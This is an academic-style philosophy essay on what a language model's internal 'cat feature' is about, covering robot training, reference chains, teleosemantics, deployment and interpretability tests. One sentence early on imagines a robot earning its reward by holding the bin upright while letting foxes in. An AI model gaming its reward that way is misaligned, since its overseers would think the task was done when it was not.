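Photographs give a model information that doesn't pass through anyone's beliefs, but the model's success may still depend on predicting a caption. Action can change what counts as success. Suppose a robot controls a kitchen door and has to let the cat in and keep foxes out. Its reward falls whenever a fox gets in and knocks over the bin, whatever the gardener thinks the animal is and however much it looked like a cat on camera. The difference between cats and foxes then helps explain which internal states the training keeps, just as flies help explain the frog's internal states.

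Some links are nearer still, such as the sensor that detects the bin falling over. A robot that learned to hold the bin upright could earn the same reward while letting every fox in.

*Vision-language-action models* come closest to this kind of training. They take in camera images and instructions and produce movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text, or on text and images, and train it further on robot tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss RT-2 and OpenVLA, and their 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* adds Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. The training data for the newer models includes records of the robot's position and movements as well as images and language. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that such a model may inherit content from the language model inside it, and that selection for successful actions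 can add to that content.

A language model can also direct a robot without being trained on the results. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and a separate component moves the robot. If the robot drops the apple, the language model's weights don't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about. They also note that SayCan's outputs are goals rather than statements. "Pick up the apple" isn't false when there is no apple, so failing to do it doesn't straightforwardly misrepresent the world.

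The contrast is clear when training depends on outcomes, but less clear when a robot model learns by imitation. Suppose developers record a person operating the kitchen door and train the model to reproduce the movements. An operator who mistakes a fox for a cat will open the door, and the model will get the best score by opening it too. Training then depends again on a person's beliefs, as it does when raters judge a chatbot's answers. Developers could let outcomes influence training by discarding every recording in which a fox got in.

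Outcome-based training doesn't need a body either. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a software agent can get feedback from a digital environment with its own consistent rules. They are writing about intelligence rather than content, but the point applies to content too. An agent that deletes the wrong file will find the file missing, which could help give it states about files. But such feedback, like that from programming tests and proof checkers, doesn't connect the agent with cats.

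Trained robot models may also fail to use the connections between instructions and actions that developers expect. Xie and Alanwar tested whether robot models follow their instructions. When only the instruction indicated which task to do, one model completed the right task in 97% of trials. In other scenes, the layout had identified the task during training, so the model could succeed without using the instruction. When the researchers swapped the instruction in those scenes, the model never completed the task it was told to do. A model trained on both kinds of scene completed the instructed task in 98% of trials in the first kind, but in none of the trials with swapped instructions in the second. Another model, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither the new task nor the original one in 42%.

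These robots had cameras, bodies and a physical task, yet their training did not make them use the instruction where another cue was enough. Similarly, if the cat always came to the kitchen door and the fox always came to the shed door, a robot could do its job perfectly by checking which door it was at. For training to favour a state that tracks cats, developers would have to let both animals come to both doors.

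## Reference inherited from human writers

Cameras and outcome-based rewards can connect a model with cats without relying on what people believe. But people often refer to things they know only from other people's words. A popular explanation in the philosophy of language is that each user of a word passes its reference on to the next. If so, human writers might connect a text-only model with cats, even though the model learns about cats only through them.

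### Luke, Peano and the beech tree

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credited Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same words, the trail wouldn't be about anybody.

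According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, what a name refers to depends on its history. People gave Peano his name, others learned it from them, and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached Luke. Hilary Putnam added that speakers also *defer* to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", they are mistaken, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

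Kripke extended the account to kinds. People use a sample to fix what "gold" refers to, namely the substance that almost all of the items in the sample are made of. Similarly, "cat" would refer to the kind that almost all of the first animals called "cats" belonged to, so a stray fox among them would not make the word mean *cat or fox*.

The account also gives a reason to look past a word's nearer causes. A sentence caused Luke to use the name "Peano", but his word refers to whoever the name already referred to, not to that sentence or its author's beliefs. The gardener's word "cat" refers to cats even when a fox prompts it, which is why the gardener's report is false. The history of "dragon", by contrast, leads back to stories, not to animals. So word histories distinguish cats from dragons, which constancy across wordings could not do.

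### Can a model join the chain?

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have histories of referring to things, so the text is more than shapes. The model has no access to those histories, but Luke still refers to Peano even though he is wrong about his word's history. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether a model belongs to the *speech community*, the group of people who share the word, and they leave it open.

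They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and can communicate only through a text screen controlled by brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to use the screen well and one day sends the sentence about Peano. They expect most people would accept that Izzy has referred to Peano. An earlier worry was that people who read about Napoleon have already encountered men, hats and horses. The example helps with this worry because Izzy has encountered none of them. But Izzy is a person, and we may be assuming that Izzy intends to use the name as other people do.

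Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need speakers' intentions to have any meaning at all. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which. They conclude that a model's outputs have no literal meaning because the model has no such intentions.

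Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention may not have to be demanding. Children refer to things without thinking about speech communities, so an implicit tendency to follow the community's use might be enough. They consider it a hard question whether models have even that tendency.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that reference doesn't require intentions, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. On this view, a person's intention matters because it keeps their use of a word continuous with earlier uses, and it matters mainly when they first pick up the word. After that, people use names automatically, and it is enough that they don't intend to change the reference. A model's design provides the same continuity, because developers build the model to use words as the training text does.

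Green calls this strategy "needlessly controversial" in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025). One of Green's objections is that models learn from the statistics of word use, and people don't appear to learn that way. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim concerns what developers build models to do, not how models do it. People need an intention to continue a naming practice because they are free to abandon it, and models have no such freedom.

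*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a different view, that a model's words refer derivatively because of what its designers intended, even though they are not part of human chains of communication. On both views, the words get their reference from something other than the model's own intentions.

### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), reject the premise that words themselves refer to anything. In their view, people refer by using words. Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of marks, and the difference lies in how the reader's mind responds. They conclude that neither a model nor its words can refer, because the model lacks communicative intentions and the mental structures that connect language with the world.

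They also argue that causal histories suit only a narrow class of words, mainly names and terms for natural kinds. It is hard to say what "democracy" would trace back to, or what place "here" refers to when a model writes it. "Cat" belongs to the narrow class, however, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Another objection is that models process tokens, and tokens needn't have such histories. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has ever used "lessness" to name anything. But single letters don't name anything either, and the words they spell still have histories.

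Their most interesting case is a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think that even if it wrote as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia, its fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that this model's words wouldn't refer, since ant trails have no history of reference. The example seems to illustrate Mandelkern and Linzen's view more than refute it.

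It also shows an awkward consequence that their view shares with theories based on training history. If the trails happened to match Wikipedia word for word, the two models could have identical weights, yet only one model's words would refer. Putnam's *Twin Earth* thought experiment has a similar result. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. Their word refers to that liquid, even before anyone knows chemistry. A model trained there on the same text as one on Earth would inherit a different reference for "water".

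### From the word to the feature

Even if "cat" in a model's output refers to cats, the model's cat feature may not be about cats. Søgaard notes that "having semantics" can mean producing words with content or having internal states with content, and a machine can do the first without the second.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a page that falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a malfunctioning photocopier. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the biographer's word did. They call this *derivative* reference. A program that copied single words at random from its data would also produce words that refer, although the strings would be gibberish and the program, like the photocopier, would have no internal state about Shakespeare.

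The easier it is for words to refer, the less we can infer from their reference about whatever produced them. Koch's argument is a clear example, because it is meant to show that a model's words refer even if nothing inside the model is about anything.

Luke differs from the photocopier because he can do more than repeat the sentence. He can ask when Peano lived, or write "that mathematician" instead of the name. Some state of his guides all these uses. The cat feature resembles that state more than it resembles anything in a photocopier, printing press or parrot:

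| What produces the words | Can the words refer? | Does one internal state guide many different words for the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Ants | no | no |
| Photocopier or printing press | yes | no |
| Parrot that has learned to say "cat" | perhaps | presumably not |
| Model with a cat feature | yes, if Mandelkern and Linzen or Koch are right | yes |
| Luke | yes | yes |

A researcher who strengthens a model's cat feature can turn its reply towards cats in whatever words suit the conversation, rather than just changing a letter, as a printer does by swapping a piece of type.

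Lederman and Mahowald also say that, unlike a photocopier, models sometimes seem to invent a new name and use it for a new thing. Such a name can't inherit its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing. They argue that this behaviour is easier to explain if models have beliefs and intentions. On the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, this is evidence that models have them.

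When a feature helps determine the use of many words, it is more plausible that it has content but less clear which content it inherits. A cat feature may make "cat", "whiskers" and "purred" more likely, and those words stand for different things. Perhaps it inherits whatever the expressions that activate it have in common, such as the shared reference of "cat" and "gato". To inherit content this way, the feature would have to track reference rather than spelling. A feature that promoted the letters "cat" everywhere, including in the "cat" command that displays a file, would also have formed from people's uses of "cat", but it wouldn't be about animals.

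Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example of "bat", which can refer to a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. If a model has a separate feature for each, the one that is active when the model writes "bat" might play the role they assign to the speaker's intention. But the feature would then help determine what the word refers to, so the word's reference couldn't fully explain the feature's content.

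A feature that follows reference to cats perfectly could still be about talk of cats rather than cats themselves. A library shelf labelled "Cats" might hold books in several languages. The word on the label refers to cats, but the librarian uses it to sort books. The gardener's diary about "the cat on my lawn" belongs on that shelf even though the animal was a fox, as does a book full of mistakes about cats. If the cat feature works like the shelf label, its activation on the gardener's sentence is correct, but if it works like the word "cat" in that sentence, its activation is part of the gardener's mistake.

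Baggio and Murphy's fallback position is a better fit for a state that sorts texts by topic, as a shelf label does. They allow that a model's text can be *about* electrons in the sense that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. They suggest explaining a model's skill at sorting texts this way through internal states that don't have to refer. A state can sort texts by topic whether or not the texts are true.

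Gareth Evans, whose theory rivals Kripke's, held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that people associate with it. A feature helps a model to store information, so we could ask where that information came from. Koch adapts the theory by treating statistics about the surrounding words as the model's counterpart of the information people associate with a name. The nearest source of those statistics is text. To get from text to things in the world, such as cats, Koch asks about the dominant source of the *writers'* information, which assumes that we should pass over the writers' link in the causal chain.

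### Profiles learned from human practice

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, tries to connect words to internal states. Rhee accepts that reference can pass through a history of use, but objects that this doesn't explain how inherited reference guides what a model does. To explain this, Rhee proposes the *referential profile*, a structured pattern of descriptions, contrasts, inferences and corrections that lets people keep track of the same thing across contexts. The profile of "Paris" includes that it is the capital of France, contains the Louvre, and is a different place from Paris, Texas.

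People build such profiles partly from perception and memory. Rhee argues that a model can acquire only a derivative form of them, from the traces that these practices leave in text. Training spreads the traces over many weights. Each weight determines how strongly one number in the network affects another, and no single weight stands for Paris.

The training rule helps to explain how one word can come to have several profiles. If $z_v$ is the model's score for a possible next word $v$, and $p(v)$ is the probability it gives that word, then the loss $L$ changes with the score as follows:

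$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}p(v)-1 & \text{if } v \text{ is the actual next word}\\ p(v) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1, and the next word is "France". The gradients of the loss with respect to their scores are −0.4 and 0.1, so training raises the score for "France" and lowers the score for "Texas". A passage about the town of Paris, Texas, pushes the scores the other way. Over many passages, the model learns to use the surrounding words to determine which Paris is meant.

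Rhee cites the Golden Gate Bridge feature as evidence that such profiles exist. The name reaches the model as several tokens, none of which stands for the bridge, yet a single feature responds to the whole name. Rhee also cites Dai and colleagues, who studied the older model BERT and found neurons that help the model express particular facts. A model can express the link between Paris and France in response to differently worded prompts, so a profile needn't depend on one fixed phrase.

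This explains the mechanism better than a bare chain of borrowings does, and it helps explain why a feature differs from a piece of type. But it doesn't determine which link in the chain the feature is about. Rhee allows a profile to converge on "an entity, situation, relation, or domain", and a domain could be a subject that people discuss. Rhee also says a model's parameters may encode traces of how people have referred to Paris, which would fit a feature about either the city or talk of it. Frodo has a rich profile too, with companions, a journey and mistakes about him that readers correct.

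A model's response to corrections doesn't show whether it tracks animals or only what people say about them. If a neighbour tells the gardener that the visitor was a fox, the gardener stops calling it a cat, because the word is supposed to fit the animal. A model that has learned this practice will also start writing "fox" once the neighbour's remark appears in the text. But a model that tracked only what people say would do the same, because after the correction people no longer say that the animal was a cat.

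## How later use bears on content

Once the neighbour explains that the visitor was a fox, a gardener who likes cats but wants foxes off the lawn will stop calling it a cat and stop leaving food out. *Consumer-based* theories start from effects on behaviour like this. On these theories, a state's content depends on what has to be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed, rather than on what caused the state.

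### What success requires

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each proposed a theory of this kind in 1984. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau explains the idea with vervet monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call, which helps only if an eagle is there. The call therefore means *eagle*, even if clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of the calls.

The monkey that calls is the *producer* and the monkeys that respond are the *consumers*. In general, a producer makes a state R, and a consumer responds to it with behaviour B, whose purpose is an end E. The content of R is the condition C that ensures B achieves E. Millikan adds that the consumer must achieve E in the "Normal" way, meaning the way that explains why consumers of that type survived.

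Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a state, and its prey-catching system responds by darting out the tongue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, neither light nor a retinal image feeds a frog, so on this theory, the state seems to be about the food.

The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a doubt about this. Frogs normally catch flies only if light from the fly forms an image on the retina, so perhaps success requires the image too. One reply is to take the state as given and vary the other two:

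$$P(\text{meal}\mid R,\text{fly},\text{image})=P(\text{meal}\mid R,\text{fly},\text{no image})>P(\text{meal}\mid R,\text{image},\text{no fly})$$

If an electrode triggered the state as a fly passed, the frog would still get its meal. If an image triggered it with no fly present, the frog would get nothing. The fly therefore screens off the image, whereas with correlation the nearer cause screened off the farther one. This is why consumer-based theories tend to favour distal contents. The reply is open to objection, because an electrode isn't part of the Normal way frogs catch flies. A defender has to say that the image explains how the state arose, while the fly explains why snapping helped.

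The theory might also go too far. Catching a fly helps only if the frog swallows and digests it, so why not say that the state is about nutrients? Papineau answers that each part of an animal has a *specific* function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. A heart that pumps has done its job even if the lungs fail to supply oxygen. Similarly, the prey-catching system has done its job once it catches the fly. (Millikan's own answer is *frog food*.)

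The number of uses a state has also matters to its content. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that evolve a state triggered by red things, which they then approach. This leads them uphill at sunrise, away from predators that hunt in the valley. On a consumer-based theory the state means something like *no predators here*, but Pietroski thinks it plainly means *red*. Papineau replies that *no predators here* is a reasonable reading if the state only takes kimu out of danger. If it also helped them find apples and avoid blood, redness might well be the condition that made all these activities succeed. The cat feature is more like the second kind of state, because a model uses it to answer questions, translate and tell stories.

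### Three kinds of consumer

The most obvious consumers of the cat feature are the model's later layers. Others are the people who act on its answers and the software that carries out its instructions. Suppose that the gardener's sentence about "the cat on my lawn" reaches each of them:

| Consumer | What it does when the feature is active | What counts as success | What the feature is then about |
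|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers predicting text | make "purred" and "hissed" more likely | the actual next word had a high probability | text that continues as text about cats does |
| Gardener following advice | gives the animal a flea treatment made for cats | the animal gets better | cats |
| Software agent ordering supplies | buys cat food | the animal eats it and stays healthy | cats |
| Software agent filing posts by topic | puts the post in the "Cats" folder | readers find posts on the subject they want | talk of cats |

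The feature is right about the gardener's fox in the first and last rows and wrong in the other two. Consumer-based theories favour whatever the consumer's success depends on. For some consumers that is only text, so these theories don't always favour the distal candidate.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* supports a textual answer in the case of prediction. It applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that gives each word a vector. Mallory argues that these vectors both describe the contexts in which words appear and direct a response. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related point about features. A model learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so helps it produce the right output, so how it sorts its inputs depends on what it has to do with them.

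A feature's content may also depend on what happens beyond the later layers. Papineau discusses consumers whose only job is to make further representations. For example, one part of the visual system detects edges, and another uses its signals to represent whole objects. The signals are about edges in the world because the second part uses them in ways that suit edges. The second part's output is about objects because something further along uses that output in ways that suit objects. By the same reasoning, what the later layers do with the cat feature depends partly on what happens to the words they produce. If those words guide the treatment of cats, the feature's contribution may be about cats after all.

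The gardener, however, reads the words and never encounters the feature. The words already refer to cats by convention, so the gardener's success isn't needed to give them that meaning. That success can at most help explain what the feature contributes to producing useful words.

A representation can have several consumers but only one content. The frog's tongue and digestive system both depend on the same fly, so their conditions for success nearly always coincide. For the cat feature, the consumers' conditions for success differ whenever text about a cat is mistaken. One could then say that the feature has a separate content for each consumer, or follow Bergman, who argues that some representations have no single determinate content, much as there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. For a feature that serves all four consumers equally, Bergman's view seems more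 accurate than choosing one consumer's content, but it would be a poor description of a model whose only job was to advise vets.

### The same weights in a new product

If present consumers determine content, selling a model could change what its features are about. In the earlier example, a veterinary service and a market researcher used identical copies of one model. Suppose the researcher sells its copy to the vets. The cat feature's activation on the gardener's sentence would then become a mistake, even though no weights had changed.

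*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a drinks machine containing a device that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter. Somebody moves the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and composition. The device responds exactly as before, but now accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Dennett thinks that only the purposes of the people who build and use the device determine which response is a mistake. He also thinks that when more than one interpretation of a human thought has good support, no deeper fact decides between them.

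*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* accepts this kind of change in content because it ties content to deployment rather than training. Papineau and Millikan would presumably say that the vets' copy keeps its old content at first, because no history of helping cats yet explains why its states are there.

A theory based on present use also needs to distinguish a new use from a misuse. Ruyant points out in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon doesn't turn it into an inaccurate map of Brussels. Ruyant concludes that what a model represents depends on norms of appropriate use, which its makers or an established practice can set. On this view, language models represent a class of appropriate texts, because their makers train them on text and call them language models.

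Ruyant's distinction is useful, but his conclusion about language models is less convincing. Makers who reward accurate answers, and sell the model as a source of them, have helped establish a norm about the world. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes the opposite view to Ruyant's of the makers' purpose, holding that they design such a model to produce true sentences relevant to a question. If norms determine content, the vets' contract and instructions could change those norms overnight, while one customer's odd use would not.

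Past selection and present use could also jointly determine content. Training would determine which conditions the feature can track, and deployment would determine which of those conditions matters to success. Pretraining gave the cat feature connections that suit both cats and talk of cats, so either product can use it. Installing the model in a harbour could not by itself make the feature about tides, because pretraining did not equip it to track them.

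A transplant experiment shows why the match between producer and consumer matters. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting activations from Qwen2 into another model, Phi-3. This measurably shifted Phi-3's output towards topics related to the original input, but when Phi-3 wrote freely, its text diverged from the source's content. Millikan requires producer and consumer to have adapted to each other, and Qwen2 and Phi-3 had not. In the vets' copy, the later layers did develop alongside the feature.

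Deployment also creates a history of selection. If the vets keep one version of the model because patients do well with it and drop another because they don't, success with cats helps explain why the first version is still in use. But the vets are selecting whole models, so this would give the cat feature a new function only if the feature contributed to the difference in patients' outcomes.

### The model or the whole loop

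A language model may be only one component of an agent system. The later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* lists several possible bearers of content: the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use extended over time. It suggests that different components may acquire content in different ways.

The choice of bearer affects how distal a signal's content is. Papineau assigns the frog's signal to the prey-catching system because the signal first appears when we take that system apart. A pet-care agent comes apart into a camera, a memory file, an ordering program and a language model. The cat feature appears only when we take apart the language model, whose most immediate effect is to produce tokens. So the rule that kept the frog's content from being too distal might limit the cat feature's content to text. The model's training could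 still extend that content beyond text, since producing the *right* tokens might mean producing true ones.

A note in the agent's memory file is a better candidate than the cat feature for being about the animal. Suppose the model reads the gardener's message and writes "cat at back door", and the agent uses the note to decide whether to unlock the door. If the camera then shows a fox, the agent can correct the note before acting. The note is part of a process that includes checking the animal and whose success depends on it. The cat feature may have been active only while the model read the message.

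Rosa Cao reached a similar conclusion about brains. According to *Evolving Enactivism*, she holds that single neurons, as consumers, receive "vanishingly little" content, and that the whole organism, which can act flexibly, is the best example of a system that uses meaningful information. If that applies to agents, we should look for content about cats in the loop first, and then ask what the feature contributes to it. For a chatbot without tools, users would have to supply the rest of the loop.

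### Content as a choice of description

It may be a mistake to search for a single correct link. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan argues that no special relation connects an internal state with what it represents. On this view, a scientific theory describes a system's computation and the environmental features that make it useful. Saying that a state represents an edge or a fly is a *gloss*, an informal description that helps people relate the mechanism to the ability they want to explain.

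In reply to a reader, Egan applies this to the frog. The frog's internal state could mean *fly* if we are explaining the frog's place in its environment, *food* if its survival, and *small dark moving thing* if the workings of its prey-catching mechanism. Likewise, "cats" would suit an explanation of why a model's advice helps sick cats, and "text about cats" would suit an explanation of how the model predicts the next word.

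Some glosses are bad whatever the purpose. For example, "pictures of cats" is a bad gloss for a feature in a text-only model, because pictures neither activate the feature nor explain its success. But if Egan is right, two researchers who gloss a feature differently for different purposes need not disagree.

The reader objected that researchers have to interpret a mechanism before they can decide which correlations matter. Egan accepts that researchers start from an ability described in terms of content, such as seeing where an object is, but denies that their explanation must also use such terms. Heemskerk (2025) disagrees with Egan, arguing that content is explanatory in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether one can treat content as pragmatic while treating its vehicles as real. That question is pressing for language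 models because researchers choose the size of the sparse autoencoder, which helps determine whether they find one cat feature or several.

### What a label predicts

A label is a more useful explanation if it predicts something that a rival label doesn't. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, if amplifying a vector makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the vector represents cats. But we would expect more talk of cats whether the vector represents cats or cat-related text.

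A better test would give the model a case where the two differ. Suppose the prompt contains the gardener's post about "the cat on my lawn", followed by a report that a camera showed a fox. The researcher asks which animal visited, and separately whether the post belongs in a collection of writing about cats. Before any intervention, the model answers "a fox" and "yes".

| Intervention | If the label "cats" is better | If the label "cat-related text" is better |
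|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the feature slightly | "a cat" becomes a more likely answer to the first question | the first answer hardly changes, and the second becomes more confident |
| Weaken the feature | "a fox" becomes more confident, and the post stays in the collection | "a fox" hardly changes, and the model becomes less willing to include the post |

The changes would have to be small, because strengthening a cat feature too much might put the word "cat" in every answer. If both answers changed together, the model might be using one state for both, and neither label would be better. If they changed separately, the labels would differ in more than wording. Egan could accept that this result shows which gloss fits the mechanism without concluding that the feature has that content independently of anyone's purposes.

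To apply a consumer-based theory to a feature, researchers need to know which passages activate it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that they also have to trace how the model's components interact.

### Can scientific practice choose a theory?

*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that, at least in neuroscience, we can't use researchers' successful explanations to determine which theory of content is right. For a fair test, scientists would have to describe a state's content consistently and without relying on the theory under test.

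Studies describe a nerve cell in the ears of moths inconsistently, as responding to ultrasound, to the calls of bats, or to the risk that a bat will attack. The distality problem involves much the same choices, and Neuronpedia's labels for the cat feature vary in a similar way.

Philosophers can instead work out which content an explanation needs, but their answer may then depend on their own theory of content. Neander concluded that a toad's state is about worm-like things, not prey, because neuroscientists explain the toad's behaviour by what its neurons are sensitive to. According to the abstract, her conclusion follows only if content requires such sensitivity, which is part of her own theory.

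Research on language models has the same weakness. Researchers who label a feature from the passages that most activate it have already favoured its causes, and those who label it by steering have favoured its effects. Neither label is therefore neutral evidence about whether causes or effects determine content.

The abstract suggests also judging theories by their simplicity and coherence, while expecting them not to contradict good science. Experiments can do somewhat more than check for such contradictions when a theory ties content to a model's present workings, because the theory predicts what an intervention should change. They can do much less for a theory on which deployment alone changes content, since the vets' copy would respond to every intervention exactly as it did the day before the sale.
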